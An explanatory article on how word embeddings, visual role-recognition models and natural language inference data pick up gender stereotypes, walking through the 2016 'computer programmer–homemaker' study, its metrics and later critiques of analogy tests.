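# Gender stereotypes learned from data in word embeddings, visual role recognition and natural language inference

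## What are these three tasks, and what counts as a learned stereotype?

Machine learning systems for language and images learn from large collections of material that people have written, photographed or labelled. The patterns they learn include associations between gender and work. Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers documented these associations in three kinds of system and asked how closely they match stereotypes, which are widely held beliefs that link a group to a trait, role or occupation.

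The title of Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, comes from an analogy that a popular word embedding completed. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied an image model that labelled most cooks as women. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for stereotypes in a collection of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. The three studies concern quite different tasks, and "bias" means something slightly different in each.

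### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one list of numbers, called its vector. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector whether the text is about rivers or money. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases from Google News. The useful information is in the vectors' positions relative to one another, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single number.

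The numbers come from a prediction exercise. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, a method in which a program goes through a text word by word and tries to predict each word's neighbours, up to ten on either side in the paper's experiments. If the text reads "the nurse checked her chart", the program should give a high probability to "checked", "her" and "chart" when it reaches "nurse". It starts from random vectors and adjusts them a little after each prediction to make the real neighbours more probable.

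Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the formula. The probability of finding the neighbour c near the word w is

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Z(w)

Here v(w) is the embedding vector of w, u(c) is a separate vector for c as a neighbour, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every word in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training looks for the vectors that maximize the average logarithm of p(c | w). Since Z(w) can have millions of terms, programmers often use negative sampling instead, where the program only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random.

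*An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) states that words appearing in the same contexts must yield the same predictions, so training pulls their vectors together. Embeddings pick up gender associations in the same way. If "she" and "her" appear near "nurse" more often than near "surgeon", the vectors for "nurse" and "surgeon" will reflect that difference, although nobody has labeled either word as female or male.

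The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only direction counts. A high cosine means that two words occur in similar contexts, which is weaker than meaning the same thing: "France" and "Italy" are close.

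Vectors also support a kind of arithmetic. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the closest word to the result is "queen". The formula above explains why this tends to work. Taking logarithms gives

u(c) · v(w) = log p(c | w) + log Z(w)

so adding two word vectors multiplies the probabilities that go with them. Mikolov and colleagues use this to explain why sums of vectors make sense, and by the same logic subtracting a vector divides. The combined vector therefore favours each neighbour c roughly in proportion to

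p(c | king) × p(c | woman) / p(c | man)

"Throne" appears much more often near "king" than near "man", so it keeps a high score. "His" is common near both, so the division cancels it. "Woman" brings in "her", and "queen" is the word that appears near both "throne" and "her".

This is an approximation, and it works less consistently than the famous example suggests. On a test of almost 20,000 analogies, Mikolov and colleagues found that one set of skip-gram vectors gave exactly the right word for 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Their search also excludes the words in the question, such as "king", from the possible answers, which matters a good deal when analogies are used as evidence of stereotypes. The arithmetic also does not separate words that are female by definition, such as "queen", from words that are associated with women only by custom, such as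 "homemaker".

### Visual role recognition

Visual role recognition means naming the activity in an image and who or what fills each role in it. Researchers call it visual semantic role labelling, or situation recognition. *Situation Recognition* (Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi, 2016) introduces the standard dataset, imSitu, which contains about 126,000 images from Google image search. Each image is labelled with one of 504 verbs, and each verb has its own short list of roles, taken from FrameNet, a dictionary of verbs compiled by linguists. Crowd workers filled each role with a noun from WordNet, a large lexical database.

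Alizadeh and Di Eugenio (2020), in *A Corpus for Visual Question Answering Annotated with Frame Semantic Information*, reproduce the labels of one image whose activity is "cooking":

| Role | Noun |
|---|---|
| Agent (who cooks) | boy |
| Food | meat |
| Container | wok |
| Tool | spatula |
| Place | kitchen |

This format records gender only through the noun a worker writes in the agent role, such as "boy" or "woman". Workers were told to use the most specific noun that applied, which discouraged plain "person". Three workers labelled every image, and at least two of them chose the same noun for about 77% of the roles. "Man" appeared in more roles than any other noun in the dataset, 798 of 1,788.

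A program could predict the activity, the tool and the agent separately, but the model that Yatskar and colleagues released with the data scores whole combinations. The probability of a combination is proportional to

(score of the verb) × (score of the noun in role 1) × (score of the noun in role 2) × …

and the score of each noun depends on the verb as well as on the image. "Spatula" as the tool of "cooking" has its own learned weight, separate from "spatula" as the tool of any other activity. Zhao and colleagues point out the benefit: a model can label a barely visible spatula correctly because spatulas are common in cooking. Evidence also flows the other way, since a clearly visible spatula raises the score of "cooking", and "cooking" then changes the scores of all the possible agents.

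The model predicts the agent's gender in the same way. If the person has their back to the camera and the image fits "man" and "woman" equally well, the model will tend to choose whichever noun appeared more often with "cooking" in training. Using the links between labels also improves accuracy, so it isn't simply a design flaw. In Yatskar and colleagues' tests, joint prediction raised the accuracy of the top guess from 64.1% to 72.7% for objects and from 31.1% to 32.3% for activities.

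Researchers still use the dataset. *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (2025) trained and tested newer image models on it.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Many papers also call the task "recognizing textual entailment", as Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*.

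The best-known collection is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, presented. It holds 570,152 pairs, nearly all of them a photo caption and a hypothesis that a crowd worker wrote for it. The instructions to the workers used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave one hypothesis for each label:

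| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption leaves both open. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues note that without this assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" would not contradict a sentence about a boat sinking in the Atlantic.

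The neutral label matters most for detecting gender stereotypes. For example, the premise "A nurse is talking to a patient" leaves the nurse's gender open, so the hypothesis "A woman is talking to a patient" should be labelled neutral, and so should the same hypothesis with "man". A model that labels the first "entailment" and the second "contradiction" is relying on an association between nurses and women. Human judges also agree least on neutral. When several people labelled the same SNLI pairs, their agreement was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

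Researchers also kept using SNLI after newer models replaced those of its day. *Lost in Inference* (2024) used it as one of several benchmarks to study NLI in large language models, the technology behind current chatbots.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Authors in this field use "bias" for at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

- There may be a gender association in the data: a measured statistical tie between a word, object or activity and one gender. Counting is enough to establish it.
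- The association may match a stereotype. Counting cannot show this, because a stereotype is a belief, and somebody has to ask people what they believe.
- The association may match real employment figures. Labour statistics decide that.
- A system may make an error because of the association. This requires a task with right and wrong answers, and a case that the system would have got right if the gender had been different.

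In the Google News embedding, "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male", so there is an association. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that closeness to "woman" is unremarkable in itself, since nurses and women are all human beings, and that only the unequal distances to "woman" and "man" suggest bias. Counting only the phrases "male nurse" and "female nurse" would lead to the opposite conclusion, that nursing is a male occupation. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text, presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when it is unexpected. The embedding avoids this error because it draws on all the contexts in which a word appears.

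The association also matches a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers to judge pairs that the embedding had produced, and at least half of the ten judges rated "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon" as stereotypical. The association matches the workforce too, since most nurses are women. An association can therefore be a stereotype even if it fairly describes who holds the job.

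An association that is accurate for a group can still produce errors about individuals. If nine in ten nurses are women, an image model that labels every nurse "woman" will be right 90% of the time but wrong about every male nurse. NLI is stricter still. If a caption doesn't establish a nurse's gender, "entailment" is the wrong label for a sentence that calls the nurse a woman, even if the nurse in the photograph was one. The SNLI instructions called for sentences that were "definitely" true, and a nine-in-ten chance falls short of that. Not all entailment guidelines have been this strict. Poliak reports that those for an early entailment challenge accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain.

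It is hard to define an error for a word embedding on its own, because there is no reference answer for where the vector for "nurse" should lie. The vectors can produce errors only when another system uses them to rank, label or translate, and showing that they do requires separate evidence.

A learned stereotype is a gender association that a model has absorbed from its data and that matches a widely held belief. The association may also be true of the workforce, and it may never cause the model to make a mistake. Not all of the original papers use this definition. Zhao and colleagues compute bias only from how often "man" and "woman" occur with an activity, so their bias is an association in the data, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as biases that a group of people widely holds. Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, sorts biases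 by where they arise, for instance in the labels, in the choice of data or during learning, which is a separate question from what "stereotype" means.

### Gender as two categories

All of these studies treat gender as two categories. In the image data, the categories also depend on perception, because crowd workers chose "man" or "woman" by looking at a photograph, without asking the person in it. Zhao and colleagues say so in a footnote and add that a system in real use would need a finer analysis. Their measure counts only agents labelled as men or women, so it excludes images whose agent is labelled "person". The labels themselves may also contain stereotypes, if workers who could not see a face guessed gender from clues such as an apron.

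In text there is often no person to see, so the only evidence of gender is the words. Bolukbasi and colleagues measure gender through pairs such as "she" and "he", and SNLI contains whatever gendered words its caption writers and crowd workers chose. None of this can show how models treat people who are neither women nor men.

### The main studies in order

Bansal's survey supplies the dates for the work on embeddings and coreference after 2016.

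- 2016: Bolukbasi and colleagues examine gender stereotypes in word embeddings and propose a way to remove them.
- April 2017: Rudinger and colleagues analyse the sentences in SNLI.
- 2017: Caliskan and colleagues publish the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words lie to two other sets.
- September 2017: Zhao and colleagues present their study of image models.
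- 2018: Garg and colleagues apply embeddings to a century of text. Two teams independently release Winogender and WinoBias, which test for gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun or phrase refers to.
- 2019: Gonen and Goldberg re-examine embeddings that had undergone debiasing.
- By 2020: researchers test trained NLI models, as well as the data, for inferences from occupation to gender.

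## How did a word embedding come to pair "computer programmer" with "homemaker"?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the pair by giving a word embedding an ordinary analogy puzzle. The arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" answers "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker", which means that in the embedding

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

The same procedure completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

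The answer to the programmer puzzle has to resemble "computer programmer" and also lie further towards the female side. "Homemaker" probably fits because newspapers use it much like a job title, to tell readers who somebody is, and mostly for women. This explanation is a guess, and checking it would require the news articles themselves, which are not public, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, a short workshop paper that preceded the main study.

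In Social Media Collective's *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), Adam Kalai, a Microsoft researcher and one of the five authors, described how the work began. Social scientists among his colleagues inspired the group to look more closely at the well-known king and queen arithmetic. The group then wrote a short program that searched for the best pairs of the form "he is to x as she is to y". They ran it on the most popular public embedding of the time, built from 100 billion words of Google News. They scaled each of its 300-number vectors to length 1. From its 3 million words and phrases they took the 50,000 most frequent, then dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377.

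The result was more surprising because the embedding was trained on Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias in this text, since professional journalists wrote much of it. Kalai made the same point in KPBS's *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016), a radio report on the study, saying that people try to avoid sexist statements in news articles, yet the embedding had "some pretty blatantly sexist properties". Editors check sentences one at a time, but an embedding depends on totals over billions of words, so a newspaper that never printed a sexist sentence could still contribute to the association by mentioning more male programmers than female ones.

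### An earlier finding in reviews of professors

Ben Schmidt had already noticed gender associations in an embedding, and Bolukbasi and colleagues credit him with an independent discovery. In *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) ran skip-gram on about 14 million student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors. He subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and compared every other word with the result. "Jerk" came out as strongly male, and "ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" as strongly female.

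He then looked for what he called gendered synonyms, words that differ mainly in whether people apply them to men or women. He removed the he–she and man–woman differences from all the vectors and searched for male and female words that were now each other's nearest counterparts. This gave 377 pairs. The best fits were predictable, such as "uncle" and "aunt", but the first hundred also included "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosopher" and "sociologist".

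Schmidt offered these pairs as a way to explore language and didn't ask anyone to rate them. But "surgeon" and "nurse" also form a pair in the Google News embedding, and news reports have little in common with students' comments on their teachers, so the pair is unlikely to be a quirk of one collection of text. The 2016 study went further than Schmidt mainly by asking people whether they recognised the associations as stereotypes.

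### Occupations between "she" and "he"

The simplest test in the study places each occupation on a line between two pronouns. The position of an occupation w is

w · (she − he) / |she − he|

A positive value means that the word lies nearer "she" and a negative value that it lies nearer "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred the pronouns to "woman" and "man" because "man" has too many other uses. It can refer to mankind, for instance, or serve as a verb, as in "man the station". They left out occupations such as "businesswoman" whose spelling gives the gender away. These were the most extreme of the rest:

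| Rank | Nearest "she" | Nearest "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | homemaker | maestro |
| 2 | nurse | skipper |
| 3 | receptionist | protege |
| 4 | librarian | philosopher |
| 5 | socialite | captain |
| 6 | hairdresser | architect |
| 7 | nanny | financier |
| 8 | bookkeeper | warrior |
| 9 | stylist | broadcaster |
| 10 | housekeeper | magician |
| 11 | interior designer | fighter pilot |
| 12 | guidance counselor | boss |

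"Homemaker" ranks first on the female list, but "computer programmer" isn't among the twelve most male occupations. So the pair in the paper's title probably results more from the extreme position of "homemaker" than from anything unusual about "computer programmer". The male list also includes "protege", which isn't really an occupation, and "skipper" and "captain", which may rank high because of sports coverage.

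To test whether these positions match stereotypes, the paper used judgments from ten US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ranking by position and the ranking by these judgments had a Spearman correlation of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper calls this correlation strong, but "moderate" seems fairer to me, since the square of 0.51 is 0.26, which implies that one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings, which are coarse when only ten people vote.

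"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" repeats the projection with an embedding that another group built from web pages using GloVe, a method that starts from a table of how often words occur together. The occupations fell in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81. Both the text and the method had changed, so neither Google News nor word2vec, the software behind the original embedding, can be the whole explanation. The correlation between the two embeddings is considerably higher than the correlation between the Google News embedding and the crowd's judgments.

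### Searching for analogies

Anyone who types "computer programmer" into an analogy puzzle has already chosen where to look. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore turned the puzzle around. Their generator starts with only "she" and "he" and scores every possible pair of words x and y:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The condition on distance keeps the two words close in meaning. For vectors of length 1,

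|x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. Two words picked at random are usually much further apart.

Without the limit, the search would return "her" as the best female partner for the vast majority of words, simply because "her" is so strongly female. The researchers also tried a formula that compares the lengths of the two steps as well as their directions, but its top results included "petite–diminutive", "east–west" and "seventh inning–eighth inning", which have little to do with gender. They set the limit at 1 because that often worked well in practice. A higher limit would have produced more loosely related pairs, so the list partly reflects that choice.

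The authors took the 150 best pairs and asked ten workers about each one: does it make sense as an analogy, and does it reflect a gender stereotype? The panels judged 72 pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped. The remaining 49, about a third, convinced them on neither count. The votes on individual pairs give a better idea of what the totals contain:

| Pair (she : he) | "Appropriate" votes | "Stereotype" votes |
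|---|---|---|
| midwife : doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing : carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse : surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| cosmetics : pharmaceuticals | 1 | 8 |
| cupcakes : pizzas | 1 | 6 |
| hairdresser : barber | 6 | 5 |
| lovely : brilliant | 0 | 4 |
| kinda : guy | 1 | 0 |
| queen : king | 10 | 0 |

"Lovely" and "brilliant", the pair that gave the KPBS report its title, did not get a majority of the panel's votes. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" aren't on the list of 150 pairs. Kalai's blog post includes them in the program's output, perhaps from a longer list. But the paper presents them as the answer to a puzzle with three given words, and it reports no panel vote on them.

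The paper's count is also slightly inconsistent with its stated cut-off of five or more votes. In the votes printed in its appendix, 29 pairs have at least six "stereotype" votes and another nine have exactly five. The reported figure of 29 therefore seems to include only pairs with a strict majority. The stated cut-off would give 38 pairs, or 25% of the list instead of 19%.

The questionnaire may have raised some of the vote counts. One of its two examples of a stereotype was "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman", and after seeing it, workers were unlikely to overlook "nurse" and "surgeon". But no similar hint explains the eight votes for "cosmetics" and "pharmaceuticals".

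In the workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues had used an earlier version of the generator to produce 1,000 pairs. Workers judged pairs "stereotypical" about 21% of the time and "nonsensical" about 32% of the time. All ten workers saw a stereotype in "architect" and "interior designer", and in "professor emeritus" and "associate professor". In 505 of the 1,000 pairs, no worker saw a stereotype.

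The 26,377 words form almost 350 million possible pairs, and workers saw only those that best matched the step from "he" to "she". The 19% rate therefore doesn't estimate how much of the vocabulary carries a stereotype. Critics later questioned whether analogies are a good measure of bias at all.

### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

A single pair such as "she" and "he" is a noisy guide to gender. The difference between the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" isn't parallel to the difference between those for "gal" and "guy", because gender isn't all that separates the words in each pair. "Grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", each pair has associations of its own, and every vector contains some chance variation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs.

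They first checked the pairs against people's ideas of gender. Workers suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are female or male only by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind, and counted how often a word was closer to the expected member of a pair.

| Pair | Correct for definitions | Correct for stereotypes |
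|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Most pairs did about as well on stereotypes as on definitions, so a word's position doesn't show which of the two it reflects.

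The authors then used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction that a set of vectors has most in common. Call the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀. The first principal component is the direction g, with length 1, that makes

(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

as large as possible. Suppose there were only two differences, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). They disagree in the second number and agree in the first, so g is (1, 0). The sum along g is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 out of a total of 2, and g therefore accounts for 64% of the variation.

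In the Google News embedding, one direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and no other came close. To check whether any ten vectors would show this pattern, the researchers drew ten random vectors 1,000 times and averaged the results. The shares of variation declined only gradually from one random component to the next. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each component accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. The researchers concluded that g, the gender direction, captures much of what the ten pairs share.

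The pairs share a pattern in how people use gendered words, which is not quite the same as gender. For example, "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, though not as far along it as "female". The authors speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be responsible.

With g in hand, they defined a measure of direct bias, the association between gender and words that ought to be neutral:

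DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × the sum of |cos(w, g)|^c over all words w in N

N is the set of words that should be neutral and |N| is their number. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the result is the average size of the cosines. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts in full, which suits cases where even a small preference for one gender is unacceptable.

DirectBias was 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction, but they give no baseline, which makes the number hard to interpret. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the score for occupations is somewhat less than twice the chance level. This comparison is rough because real word vectors aren't spread out at random. An average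 can also hide a few very gendered jobs among many neutral ones. And because the formula ignores signs, an embedding that associated nurses with men and surgeons with women could get the same score as one with the usual stereotypes, so the crowd ratings are needed to link the geometry to stereotypes.

### Why "receptionist" is close to "softball"

Gender can also affect the distance between two words that are both neutral by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. They placed the occupations on a line from "softball" to "football" and found "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" at the softball end. Pitchers play softball, but bookkeepers and receptionists have no obvious link with the sport except that the embedding associates "bookkeeper", "receptionist" and "softball" with women.

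To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the authors split each vector w into a part along the gender direction, (w · g)g, and a remainder w⊥. They then compared the similarity of two words before and after removing the gender part:

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.15 and each has a component of 0.3 along g. Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their similarity, which leaves 0.06. Removing the gender component shortens the vectors, and scaling them back to length 1 raises 0.06 to about 0.066. So β is (0.15 − 0.066) / 0.15, or 56%.

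Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity (β) between "softball" and "receptionist", 35% for "waitress", 29% for "registered nurse" and 20% for "bookkeeper". For "pitcher", β was −1%, so removing gender made almost no difference to its similarity to "softball". At the football end of the line, gender accounted for 42% of the similarity between "football" and "maestro", 31% for "businessman" and 2% for "footballer".

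The 67% is a share of the similarity between the two words, so the amount attributed to gender can still be small if that similarity is weak. The figure also depends on the gender direction g being right, because β attributes to gender everything that lies along g and nothing else. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" acknowledges that there is no ground truth for indirect effects. The example is a good illustration because a plain list of similar words would give no sign that gender was involved.

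### The search engine example

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a hypothetical search. The directory of computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University had 127 pages that differed only in the students' names. Suppose someone searches for "cmu computer science phd student" with an engine that uses the embedding to judge relevance. The embedding helps because "graduate research assistant" lies near "phd student". But computer science terms lie nearer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the engine would rank John's page higher.

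Women are already a minority in the field, and such a ranking would make them even harder to find. Kalai makes this argument in Social Media Collective, using a search for programmers as his example, and adds that deleting names from the embedding would not entirely solve the problem. "Computer programmer" is also closer to "baseball" than to "gymnastics", so a hobby could have a similar effect. KPBS used the example of a company that sorts job applications.

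All of these cases are hypothetical. Bolukbasi and colleagues say so about the search engine example, and they did not report running such a search. In their workshop paper, they add that the research on embeddings in web search was a proof of concept, and that they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings.

### The gender direction in newer models

Researchers still use the method, though current language models give a word a different vector in every sentence. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) therefore averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 contexts from Wikipedia. They used nine of the ten pairs from 2016, leaving out Mary and John because they were studying first names. In four open language models, the first component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation, and in most of them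 this was much more than any other component.

They also tested how much that single direction captures. A simple classifier predicted whether a name was mostly female or male with 68% to 81% accuracy, depending on the model, using only the name's position along the direction. With the complete vectors, accuracy was 66% to 77%. The single number did about as well as the thousands in a complete vector, except in Mistral-7B, where it did worse. The text around a name also shifted its position, with "nurse" moving names towards the female side and "comedian" towards the male side. However, the positions had only a limited connection with the models' biased behaviour.

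Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, applied a related measure of gender association to about 100,000 words and phrases in 12 old and new models. In all 12, abstract terms tended to have stronger male associations. The average correlation between a term's male association and people's ratings of its concreteness was −0.17. The effect is small, but it extends well beyond occupations.

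A single direction may miss much of the gender information in an embedding. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) recount a 2020 objection by Ravfogel and colleagues that embeddings spread gender over hundreds of directions. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT, a model that adjusts a word's vector to its sentence, and used a classifier to find the line that best separated female from male words. They then tested short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). Although the pronoun shows that the plumber is female, it did not reliably move the vector for a stereotypically male occupation to the female side.

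## Did the analogy test exaggerate the bias?

The analogy test exaggerated the bias to some extent. The search that returned "homemaker" could not have returned "computer programmer", because standard analogy code leaves out every word that appears in the question. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) points out that this makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" impossible, so it isn't fair to call an embedding biased for failing to produce it. But code that can repeat words fails on most ordinary analogies, so that version of the test is a poor guide too.

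### The rule against repeated words

Mikolov and colleagues already applied the rule in 2013, when they introduced the test. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that the rule is needed because the best-scoring word is often the one the search started from. Still, Nissim and colleagues concluded from responses to an early draft that many people in the field did not know about the rule.

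For most analogies, the rule against repeating a word from the question does no harm. "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?" has one correct answer, "Japan", which isn't in the question. Some factual questions are exceptions, since the past tense of "split" is "split" and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. Questions about occupations are harder to defend because they have no correct answer. "He is to actor as she is to what?" plainly asks for "actress", but it is much less clear what "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" asks for. If that question has an unbiased answer, it is presumably "computer programmer".

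The usual search formula is 3CosAdd. For "a is to b as c is to d", it gives every candidate d the score

score(d) = cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

and returns the word with the highest score. When all vectors have length 1, this is the same as looking for the word closest to b − a + c, the arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen".

These invented two-dimensional vectors show what the rule does with the question "man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

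| Candidate | Invented vector | cos with "doctor" | cos with "man" | cos with "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| woman | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| man | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| carpenter | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

The answer is "doctor" without the rule. The rule excludes "doctor", "woman" and "man", which changes the answer to "nurse". But "doctor" is closer to "woman" than to "man" in this invented embedding, so it has no male association. The code returns "nurse" because it has to return a word, and "nurse" is the only other medical one.

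### What the Google News embedding returns

Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could repeat words, and ran the best-known questions on the Google News embedding with 3CosAdd:

| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |

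A variant of the formula that multiplies and divides the cosines gave the same six answers. The embedding does not quite produce the popular version of the second analogy, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". The answer is "nurse" for the pair "he" and "she", but "gynecologist" for "man" and "woman". A gynecologist is a doctor, and the word may be associated with women because of the patients.

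The 2016 paper's title analogy came from 3CosAdd, not from the paper's own pair generator. The generator used only the 50,000 most frequent words, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the pair was not among the 150 that crowd workers rated. Any longer list that includes it must come from a larger vocabulary or another search. When Nissim and colleagues removed the vocabulary limit, the generator's formula completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "schoolteacher". That formula can't pair a word with itself either, because the difference between the two would be zero and the pair would score 0.

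The result also depends on the exact phrase. Nissim and colleagues' 2019 preprint reports that replacing "computer programmer" with "programmer" moves "homemaker" from second place to 165th, counting repeated words. With "coder" or "hacker", "homemaker" isn't in the first 10,000. If the embedding generally linked programming with men and housework with women, at least "programmer" should give a similar result to "computer programmer". "Hacker" is a less fair comparison because it has other meanings.

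### How vocabulary and threshold change the answer

The 2016 generator needs only two starting words, which leaves researchers less room to choose a suggestive question. But they still have to choose how many words to search and the threshold, the maximum distance between the two words of a pair. Nissim and colleagues applied the formula to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and varied both settings:

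| Threshold | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or all 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The original settings, 50,000 words and a threshold of 1, give "midwife". A threshold of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.68 with "doctor", which "doctors" easily meets. At 1.2, a cosine of 0.28 is enough, and with a small vocabulary the answer is "woman". "Gynecologist" appears only in the larger vocabularies because it ranks 51,839th by frequency, slightly beyond the original limit. Researchers have no correct answer to tune these settings against, so they could defend several of them and report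 quite different degrees of bias.

The 2019 preprint also wrongly claimed that the threshold skips unbiased answers because they are too close to the original word. The threshold excludes words that are too far apart, as the published version correctly explains. The preprint's example was "she is to lovely as he is to what?", where 3CosAdd ranks "magnificent", "marvelous", "splendid" and several similar words ahead of "brilliant". The generator can rank "brilliant" above "magnificent" because it scores pairs within the threshold only by the direction of the difference between the two words, regardless of how close they are.

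### A reversed question about race

The clearest case of selective reporting concerns race. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) built embeddings from about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users and used analogies to show that they contained racial and religious stereotypes. They meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?" but accidentally asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" and found "police" among the answers. The embedding had produced the reverse of the analogy in their title. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with Manzini's group.

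Manzini and colleagues looked through a list of top answers for biased ones, and found what they expected even with the question reversed. A list of ten or twenty loosely related words will often contain something that fits a stereotype, whichever way round the question is.

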